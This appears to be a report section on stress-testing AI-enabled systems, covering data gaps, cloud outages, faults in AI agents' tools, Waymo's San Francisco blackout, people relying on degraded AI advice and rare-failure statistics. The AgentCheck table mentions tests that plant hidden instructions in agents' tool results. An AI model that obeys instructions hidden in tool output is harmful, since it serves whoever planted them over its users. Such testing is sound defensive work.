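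In the random test, estimates from nearby detectors identified congestion better than the typical daily pattern did. When a whole freeway failed, those estimates missed almost all the congestion because the most useful neighbours had failed too. MoHL did better because it also learns which detectors on other freeways tend to slow down at the same times. The study covers only one week and five freeways, but the reversal shows that relying on a random test can lead to choosing the wrong method.

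Gaps can also cluster in time. In *Uniform Inductive Spatio-Temporal Kriging* (2026), continuous gaps raised the errors of two estimation models by 26.9% and 29.3% on one dataset, whereas scattered gaps of the same total size had little effect. A test should therefore vary how many readings are missing, where they are missing and how long each gap lasts.

### Cloud and communication failures

An AI-enabled system can also lose the computing services it needs to process its data, even when the data is perfect. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted websites and apps around the world. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left a database service in northern Virginia without a working network address. The database was still running, but other programs could not find it. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but it took about 15 hours for all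 the affected services to return to normal.

A stress test that cut off only the database, for three hours, would have badly underestimated this outage. A better test would continue until everything that depends on the database has recovered, and would check whether the backup depends on it too. Two AI suppliers may also rent servers from the same cloud company. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) makes this argument about financial firms, which may be unable to see how many of them rely on the same few AI providers. Utilities could have the same problem.

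Communication links can fail along with the equipment they serve, as they did in the San Francisco power outage. A driverless car that needed remote help could have lost its connection just as many other cars were requesting help.

A slow connection can be more dangerous than a failed one because it can deliver advice based on old data. If a server takes ten minutes to answer, its advice about the power line in the earlier example relies on a flow figure that is 4 percentage points out of date. As in chaos engineering, testers can add such delays, drop messages or shut down servers, preferably on an isolated copy of the system.

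A supplier may also change the AI model without the customer noticing, which Shelby lists as a cause of grey failure. As a precaution, the customer can send the model a few questions with known answers every hour and raise an alarm if its replies change.

### Faults in the tools of AI agents

AI agents built on language models rely on external tools, such as databases and weather services, and most evaluations assume that these tools work. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests what happens when the tools fail. The software first runs the agent normally and records every tool's response. It then repeats the task with one response altered, so any new mistake is probably due to that change.

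The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. An agent passes by handling the fault safely, for example by reporting that a tool returned no result. The best of five agents passed 105 scenarios and the worst passed 77.

| Type of fault | Examples | Average pass rate of the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | No reply in time, error message, permission refused | 92% |
| Bad data | Out-of-date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty answer | 48% |
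| Security | Hidden instruction, false claim | 92% |

The agents handled visible failures much better than plausible but wrong answers. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the altered tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year. An agent advising a control room could similarly present last week's river level as today's.

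Mazumder and Lia also tested remedies on the weakest agent. When a tool did not reply in time, repeating the request raised the agent's score from three out of ten to ten. This probably overstates the benefit in a long outage, because the software altered only one response, so the second request reached a working tool. Repeating requests did not help with out-of-date data, where the score went from four to three. A change this small means little, because the same agent with no remedy passed five of the ten permission scenarios in the main test but only three in the test of remedies.

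Longer-lasting faults do more damage. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) ran 1,350 trials with two sizes of model, three kinds of agent software and three fault conditions. Most of the faults were permanent, and the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its normal score as the smaller one. The larger model still completed 91.1% of its runs under faults, so counting completed runs would have hidden much of the damage.

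Tasks with more steps are also more likely to encounter a fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults separately at each step that uses a tool. If each step has a 30% chance of a fault, a five-step task has an 83% chance of at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). Two agents are comparable only if they face the same faults on tasks of similar length.

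### Estimates, expiry rules and fallbacks

Estimating missing values keeps an AI running, but it can hide the failure from the operator. Suppose a power line's sensor stops reporting after a reading of 80%, and the software fills the gap with that last value. The screen then shows a steady 80% instead of an obvious gap, so the operator may not notice that the sensor has failed.

More sophisticated estimates can be harder to spot. In the freeway study, MoHL's reconstructed maps of traffic speed showed no visible trace of the missing blocks of data. Over the whole of a simulated failure that spread until every detector was down, MoHL found only 31% of the congestion, compared with 47% for the method that used nearby detectors. With little live data, MoHL's estimates moved towards a typical day, so it missed the unusual congestion that traffic controllers most need to know about. Displays should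 therefore mark estimated values clearly and show the age of the last real reading.

An *expiry rule* stops the AI from using a reading that is too old. For the power line, a sensible time limit depends on how soon the line could overload:

time limit = (100 − last reading) / fastest likely rise per minute − time needed to respond

If the flow can rise by 0.4 percentage points a minute and the operator needs ten minutes to respond, a reading of 80% expires after 40 minutes and a reading of 94% after five. Mazumder and Lia suggest timestamp checks for agents that use out-of-date data, but did not test the checks. An expiry rule would not catch the stuck sensor whose timestamps stay current, so the system also needs a check for unchanging values.

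A *local backup model* runs on the utility's own computers and takes over when the cloud fails. It does not help if the data are lost too. Testers should also cut the power and the network to check that the backup does not depend on them. The backup must also be accurate enough to use. On a second road network, with 170 sensors, Trafformer was the most accurate of the four forecasters when 20% of the sensors were missing, but its error was 0.485, above that network's limit of 0.42 for usable forecasts. Mamba4Traffic stayed within the limit only until about 16% of the sensors were missing, so switching from it to Trafformer at 20% would have replaced one unusable forecast with another that was slightly more accurate.

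At that point, it makes more sense to switch the forecast off. *Planned reduction of function* means deciding beforehand what the system will stop doing as it loses data or computing power. A traffic authority might use AI forecasts to set its signals while at least 90% of the sensors are working, and a fixed timetable below that. Testers should also check the return to normal. If the number of working sensors hovers around 90%, the signals could keep switching between the two plans, so the authority might wait for 95% before turning the AI back on. Delayed readings may also arrive all at once when a connection returns, and the AI must not process them as current ones.

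## Can people take over when the AI fails?

The last fallback in many AI-enabled systems is a person. A driverless car can signal a remote worker for help, and a grid operator can ignore an AI system's recommendations and run the network by hand. This may work well for one car or one bad recommendation but fail when a disaster causes hundreds of problems at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car is unsure whether to go, it can ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer. Axios reported that the remote worker advises the car but does not drive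 it.

This arrangement worked for about five hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- *Noon*: the first signals went dark, and the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- *About 3 p.m.*: Waymo began returning some cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power.
- *About 5 p.m.*: requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Replies slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
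- *About 5:55 p.m.*: Waymo suspended the service. It resumed the next day.

According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo managers later said they had not stopped sooner because the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic and the company wanted passengers to finish their trips.

Some accounts of the event give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. Some of these stops may have been due to ordinary traffic.

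In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the others, which means at most 63 retrievals, including some cars parked out of the way of traffic. This fits the 62 retrievals that a Waymo spokesman reported to KQED, along with two cases in which first responders moved a car.

These numbers understate the effect on emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

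### One queue for the whole fleet

Each car had a workable fallback, but all the cars depended on the same remote staff. The blackout was a common-cause failure that caused many cars to send requests for help at about the same time. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when few cars need help at once.

The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose 30 staff each handle one request a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute, so there is rarely much of a wait. A blackout then raises the number to 60 a minute:

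requests waiting after 30 minutes = (60 − 30) × 30 = 900

wait for a new request = 900 / 30 = 30 minutes

If requests then fell back to 20 a minute, the staff could reduce the backlog by only ten a minute. Clearing it would take 90 minutes, so a half-hour surge would cause two hours of delays.

The company's annual average wait would barely show this delay. During those two hours, 3,600 requests would wait an average of 15 minutes. But at 20 requests a minute, the company handles about 10.5 million a year, so the surge would add only 0.3 seconds to the annual average.

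A real queue eventually stops growing because a car that is already waiting does not send new requests, so a fleet of 829 cars could never have more than 829 waiting. By the time the queue levelled off, however, much of the fleet would be stopped in the road, and the resulting traffic jams might cause other cars to ask for help.

Doubling the staff to 60 would only just keep up with the surge, and on normal days they would be idle two-thirds of the time. Reducing the number of requests would probably be cheaper, especially if the company acted quickly. If it could bring requests back to normal after five minutes, only 150 would be waiting, and the existing 30 staff would clear them in 15 minutes.

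### Testing the whole fleet

A test of one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed this problem. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even a four-hour test of the whole fleet could have missed it, because the surge in requests came about five hours after the first signals went dark.

A suitable *fleet-level test* would put several hundred simulated cars on a map of the city, switch off a third of the traffic lights for at least eight hours, and send every request to one shared team. The team should be the same size as the one that would be on duty on the Saturday before Christmas. Testers could first simulate the workers using recorded answer times, then run a shorter exercise with real staff to see whether they slow down or make more mistakes under pressure.

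The test should also include the other things that went wrong in December. The company's depots would lose power, and dispatchers would call the hotline about blocked roads. Testers could measure the longest wait for an answer, the number of cars blocking traffic at once, and the delay to ambulances. They could then increase the number of dark signals until the staff could no longer keep up. An earthquake would be harder, because it could also damage roads and telephone networks. In an article carried by LexisNexis, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

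### Software fixes and later strandings

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it was starting out and had not adjusted them as its fleet grew. It has since changed its software to reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there ask about dark signals less often, and a sudden rise in such questions triggers an internal alert. Cars that ask less often make more decisions without human confirmation, so a test of the new software should count dangerous crossings as well as delays.

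Waymo's changes to staffing are harder to assess. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it was better able to add staff during major incidents, but could not say how many people it had hired for this. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted Waymo's software to receive their notices to avoid an area, but the company did not commit to this at the hearing.

Two California rules limit how long emergency crews should have to wait. A state law passed in 2024, before the blackout, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a newer rule that penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. A fleet-level test could measure how long responders wait to reach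 a person and how long cars block them.

Three days after the hotline deadline, dozens of Waymo's cars were stranded again, this time in traffic around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reported that a line of robotaxis at one junction waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Software that recognises a blackout would be little help in a traffic jam, which is a good argument for including threat-agnostic tests.

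Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote in a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet because of the forecast, but at least five cars still got stuck, according to the mayor. Remote staff took half an hour to move one of them to the side of the road, Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported. The company suspended its service at about 11 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that it withdrew its cars before the next storms, five days later.

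Withdrawing the fleet is a sensible fallback when there is time. Floods are often forecast, and even in the December blackout about five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests. But passengers lose their transport, possibly when they most need it, so a test should count lost trips as well as blocked roads.

Waymo's earlier attempts to fix its flooding problem also show why a retest needs new locations. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated their software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Similarly, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November because its cars had again entered freeway construction zones after earlier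 corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo's everyday safety record is strong by its own figures. The company says its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, including 53.5 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the March hearing, it claimed 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers would have had. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites a later claim of 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. If these comparisons are right, banning the cars altogether could lead to more injuries on ordinary days.

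But crash rates are poor evidence of how the fleet behaves in a disaster. A stationary car can block an ambulance without hitting anything, and any harm to the patient would not appear in the crash statistics. The December blackout also accounts for a tiny share of the miles driven, so even a high crash rate that day would hardly change the average.

### Working with advice that gets worse

People who rely on AI advice may have no sign that it has become unreliable, unlike a remote worker who receives a request to help a car. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a *Resilience Stress Test* for this problem, in which testers deliberately make the AI less reliable and measure how well people can still do the task. Liu tried out the measurements on data from five earlier studies with a total of 1,074 participants.

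One form of the test is for AI that gets worse and stays worse. Testers measure a person's performance before the change, *q*₀, and divide each later score by it. If there are *K* periods after the change and *q*ₖ is the score in period *k*, then:

resilience = 1 − (1/*K*) Σₖ max(0, 1 − *q*ₖ/*q*₀)

A score of 1 means the person's performance did not drop. Liu applied this measure to an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice over 30 trials. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. The group's share of good final moves dropped from 69.6% to 20.8% in the next five trials, then rose to 32.8% in the last five. These shares are 30% and 47% of the earlier level, so the group's resilience was 0.385. Only 8% of the 48 participants in the individual analysis got back to 90% of their earlier performance.

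The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the bad advice probably caused the drop. People had only ten trials to adapt and might have recovered further in a longer test.

The other form is for AI that is usually right but sometimes wrong. Each person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Testers know when the AI was wrong and compare each person's first and second answers in those cases.

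| Task | Participants | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% |

The dermatology participants, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience, lost less accuracy than the people judging art. They may have been less willing to change their minds rather than better at spotting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they kept 85% of their correct answers on average, compared with 67% in the art study. But when the AI was right, they corrected only 10% of their own mistakes, compared with 31%.

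In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance in both conditions, so that a screen design does not score well just because it discourages people from using the AI.

Recording people's first answers, before they see the AI's advice, matters too. In the trip-planning study, people seemed more vulnerable to wrong advice at some levels of task complexity than at others, but much of the difference was already present in their first answers. Without those answers, testers might have blamed the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway.

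In a logical-reasoning study with 249 participants, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to assess it more accurately. But it made no clear difference to their answers when the AI was wrong (estimated change −1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

These results are only a first check of the method. Liu examined the data while developing the method, so the results are weaker evidence than a test planned in advance would provide. None of the five tasks involved running live equipment, where people also have to deal with alarms and telephone calls.

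### Good on average, bad when the AI is wrong

People can do better with AI overall and still become much worse at catching its mistakes. As an illustration, suppose a grid operator working alone makes the right decision 80% of the time. The operator then gets an AI adviser that is right in 95% of cases. With its help, the operator decides correctly in 97% of the cases where the AI is right, but in only 30% of those where it is wrong:

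0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.94

The average has risen from 80% to 94%, so the adviser looks like a clear success. But if the operator alone would have been right in 80% of the difficult cases too, performance in those cases has fallen by 50 percentage points. Now suppose a storm makes the AI wrong half the time:

0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.635

The operator would do better with the AI switched off, unless the storm made unaided decisions much harder. A test in ordinary weather would not show this, because the AI would rarely be wrong.

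### Time, skill and staff

Switching off the AI helps only if the operator does it early enough. On the hypothetical island, the backup power station takes an hour to start, so an operator who takes over when the shortage begins is an hour too late. Testers should work back from the moment of harm to find the last time the operator can act to prevent it, then check whether the operator notices the problem, understands it and acts by then.

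The way a control room presents advice may reduce over-trust. Liu cites Nair and colleagues (2025), who found that people were less likely to follow misleading advice if they had asked for it. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) found that making automation more transparent helped people use it accurately, while feedback meant to correct their level of trust added little. A grid company could have operators make their own plan before they see the AI's, but they may not have time for this in an emergency.

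Operators also need to be able to do the job without AI. CISA's guidance warns that people who rely on AI may lose this skill, but a chess experiment lasting 30 trials cannot show what happens over several years. A utility could measure any loss by running simulator shifts without AI every few months, using different scenarios of similar difficulty, and checking whether scores decline. If the operator's success rate without AI had fallen from 80% to 60%, switching off the AI in the storm would no longer improve the results.

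Some AI systems also hand low-confidence decisions back to a person, which can overload the operator in an emergency. Suppose a system makes 200 decisions an hour and hands back 2% of them. The operator gets four an hour, which is manageable. If a storm raises the share to 30%, the operator gets 60 an hour, or one a minute, on top of the extra work the storm creates. Demand for human help then rises when people are busiest, as it did in San Francisco.

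An operator with too little time may start approving everything, and a system that keeps learning from the operator's replies could then treat its own mistakes as correct answers. Testers need to continue the run after the storm to find this, as with falsified meter readings.

AI4REALNET's protocol measures operators' workload, and FAIREST requires operators to be ready. A realistic test of workload and readiness would make the AI unreliable without warning during a simulated night shift, with only as many staff as would really be on duty, while repair crews call in for instructions.

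## What can stress tests say about rare, high-impact failures?

A stress test can find a rare failure without showing how rare it is. On the hypothetical island, homes lose power if the AI dispatcher's temperature feed freezes on a winter afternoon and the largest generator then fails. A search program might find this combination within a few hundred simulated evenings, because it deliberately searches for conditions that cause failures. The company would then know what could go wrong, but not whether to expect it once in ten years or once in ten thousand. It would need to know that to decide whether to spend a million euros on a second weather station.

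In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) separate three tasks: finding any input that makes a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure. Estimating the overall probability is the hardest task, because testers have to find every important way the system can fail and give each a realistic probability.

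### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which leaves:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, a failure that hasn't occurred in n trials could still have a rate as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, attributes the rule to Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon with 30 operations and no complications can rule out only a complication rate above about 10%. Similarly, after 50 clean runs of a grid simulation, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

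To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million runs without a failure. At one run per evening, that would take more than 8,000 years on a real grid. If a simulator takes one minute to simulate an evening, 1,000 computers could finish the runs in about two days.

The runs also have to be independent and representative. A simulated winter contains about 26,000 five-minute steps, but if it has only ten cold spells, it tests how the dispatcher handles them only ten times. Testing the dispatcher on three million mild evenings would provide even less evidence about its performance on cold ones.

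Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than putting a limit on it. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, give the standard formula for the typical relative error of plain random sampling:

relative error = √((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a 10% error takes about 100 million test runs, because that precision requires seeing about 100 failures. At a minute per run, one computer would need 190 years.

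### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures common in the test and then corrects the result. Testers draw each set of conditions *x* from an artificial distribution *Q* instead of the realistic distribution *P*, and give each run a weight:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *f* is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. Suppose the island's temperature feed freezes on one evening in 1,000, its largest generator fails on one evening in 1,000, and the two faults are independent. The company simulates each fault in half of its runs, so a quarter of the runs contain both. The weight of those runs is:

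(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.000004

If 250 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 5.5%. Plain sampling would need about 330 million runs to be as accurate. The difference is this large because the company already knew which two faults to make common.

If the company misses one of the ways the dispatcher can fail, the estimate can be badly wrong without looking uncertain. Suppose the dispatcher also fails when its server restarts during the evening peak, which happens once in 100,000 evenings, and the company leaves this fault at its natural rate. There is a 99% chance that the fault never appears in the 1,000 runs. The estimate would then stay at one in a million, although the true rate is 11 in a million.

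Dependent faults cause a different error. If the weather station and the generator's controls share a substation that fails once in 10,000 evenings, one failure there can cause both faults. The company calculated its weights as if the faults were independent, so its estimate would be about 100 times too low, no matter how many runs it made.

Experiments confirm both the savings in runs and the danger. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a method in which a neural network learns which disturbances to make more common. They applied it to four simulated systems that fail between two and seven times in 100,000 runs. The table averages ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The last column roughly estimates the savings in runs, based on the fact that the error of plain sampling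 shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

| Simulated system | Error of plain sampling | Error of the learned method | Approximate saving in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 81% | 6% | 180-fold |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 28% | 9% | 10-fold |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 18% | 9-fold |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 9% | 70-fold |

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method, an older form of importance sampling, found only one of these failures. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, yet they varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials. A tester who repeated the method ten times would have taken this agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that importance sampling is right on average, but that with few simulations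 it is hard to know how much to trust a single estimate.

Most of the controllers in that experiment followed fixed rules. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways in simulated camera images, generated from the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. Their method fits a fast statistical model to the results so far, uses it to choose the next runs, and then does the importance sampling on that model. They report that, across their test problems, the method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives from "orders of magnitude fewer samples". The runway problem has only two inputs, so it is much easier to cover than a grid with hundreds of sensors.

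In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source system for driverless cars, in a simulation of a Michigan test site. The simulator made nearby vehicles drive dangerously more often than real ones do, then weighted the results to correct for this. Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

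The researchers put the saving from importance sampling at "orders of magnitude", but it matters little for a car this unsafe, because plain sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, plain sampling would take about 33 million miles, so importance sampling becomes valuable.

The simulator is most likely to miss failures peculiar to the AI, in situations that a person would find easy. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper on the method, says that the simulator identifies dangerous manoeuvres using a model of how a human driver would respond. These failures may therefore appear no more often than they would in plain sampling.

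### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* approaches a rare failure in stages. The island company could use it like this:

1. It simulates 1,000 ordinary evenings and records the lowest level of spare power in each.
2. It keeps the worst tenth.
3. It makes small random changes to the weather and faults in those evenings. It keeps a change only if the new evening is still plausible and no better than the threshold set by the worst tenth.
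4. When it has 1,000 of these harsher evenings, it keeps the worst tenth of them, and repeats the process until the worst evenings are failures.

The probability of failure is the product of the stages:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × …

Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to a probability of one in a million, and estimating it this way takes about 6,000 runs. The typical error would be at least 23%, because errors from all six stages add up and simulated evenings that branch from the same parent resemble each other. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

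Subset simulation can go wrong at the first stage. If the evenings that look worst early on lead to a minor kind of failure, the search concentrates on them and drops the evenings that would have led to the main kind. Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran a close relative of subset simulation 100 times on a problem designed to be misleading. The estimates formed two clusters, because some runs reached the most important failures and others did not. A company that ran the method once would not know whether its estimate included those failures. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's own method records the regions it has explored and directs later searches elsewhere.

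Subset simulation also needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, but some systems give only a yes or no. A runway detector, for example, either finds the runway or does not. Published tests also often do not cover the rarest failures. For example, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results from a method that combines subsets with importance sampling, for failure probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000.

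### Extreme value theory

*Extreme value theory* estimates events beyond the record from the largest events within it. It can use real measurements, so it does not always need a simulator. For many kinds of data, values above a high threshold *u* approximately follow this formula:

P(*X* > *u* + *y*) ≈ P(*X* > *u*) × (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* describes how far values typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly larger values become rare. If *ξ* is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

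Suppose the island has records of 10,000 evenings, and the dispatcher's demand forecast was more than 10 MW too low on 100 of them. The scale is 2 MW, and the company wants to know the chance of an error above 30 MW.

| Shape *ξ* | Chance of an error above 30 MW |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | Zero, because errors cannot exceed 20 MW |
| 0 | One evening in 2.2 million |
| 0.2 | One evening in 24,000 |

With only 100 large errors, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1. If the best estimate is zero, the 95% range is about −0.2 to 0.2. The same records are then compatible with a particular extreme error being impossible and with it being expected about once in 67 years.

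Even this range assumes that the 100 evenings are independent. If the large errors came from six cold spells, the company has far less information than the calculation assumes. The formula also assumes that the causes of moderately large errors work the same way at the extreme. On the island, backup heaters switch on below −5°C and double the effect of each further degree drop, so a curve fitted to milder evenings would underestimate the errors on colder ones.

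### The limit set by the simulator

Importance sampling corrects for how testers chose their runs, but not for what the simulator leaves out. Suppose the simulator gives the dispatcher a failure rate of one in ten million evenings. In reality, the dispatcher also stops once in 10,000 evenings because its log files fill the disk, and nobody included the disk in the simulation. The true failure rate is:

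1/10,000 + 1/10,000,000 = 0.0001001

This is about 1,000 times the simulated estimate. If engineers then made the simulated part ten times safer, the true rate would fall by less than 0.1%. The simulated estimate can't show whether the dispatcher is safe enough, and more runs would only make that estimate more precise.

The company cannot easily rule out causes missing from the simulator by watching the real system. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 evenings without a failure, or 82 years, to show that the overall failure rate is below one in 10,000. Ten years without a failure would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,200. Any claim of a much lower rate depends on assuming that the simulator includes every important cause. A fleet of 1,000 cars collects 30,000 days of driving in a month, but cars running the same software in the same weather are not independent.

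Checking a simulator against real events is of limited help in studying rare failures. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes to match real crash statistics, so the agreement is partly a result of tuning. The comparison also covers only human drivers, not Autoware's cameras or software. The test covered dry daytime conditions on roads with a 30 mph limit, so its crash rate does not apply to a night-time blackout.

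### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argues that testing cannot establish the reliability that some systems need. Its example is software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures on average. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still have to wait 114 years to expect a single failure, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

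They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

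Even a long test can miss this problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. AI models from different suppliers may share a weakness if they learned from the same data. This probably happened with the weather models that missed the same record-breaking events.

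Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A program that makes one decision a day, tested at a tenth of a second per decision, could meet their target in 1.32 years. An AI that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand fits this exception much better than a flight controller does. However, the test would need more than 400 million realistic days of weather and demand. A utility has records of a few thousand days, so nearly all the data would have to come from a simulator, and the result wouldn't account for anything the simulator left out.

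The argument has held up well. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concluded that the reliability people can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

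### Replies from proof and prior evidence

In *formal verification*, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* calls for such methods in life-critical systems, but warns that they are practical only if engineers design the system to suit them. Large neural networks usually do not meet this condition, and Moss and colleagues describe verification at that scale as still a challenge.

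A company could instead verify a small program that checks the AI's commands. On the island, the company might prove that the checker rejects every schedule with less than 20 MW of reserve above forecast demand. This would remove a class of errors, but the protection depends on an accurate forecast. If the temperature feed stops updating and the forecast is too low, the checker could work as proved and still approve a schedule that leaves homes without power.

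Another reply is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using Bayesian statistics to combine a clean test record with this prior knowledge. They warn that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to bad decisions. For example, a new controller with 300 clean runs has an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. A utility that treated this bound as the actual rate might keep an older controller known to fail 0.5% of the time, even if all the other evidence favoured the new one.

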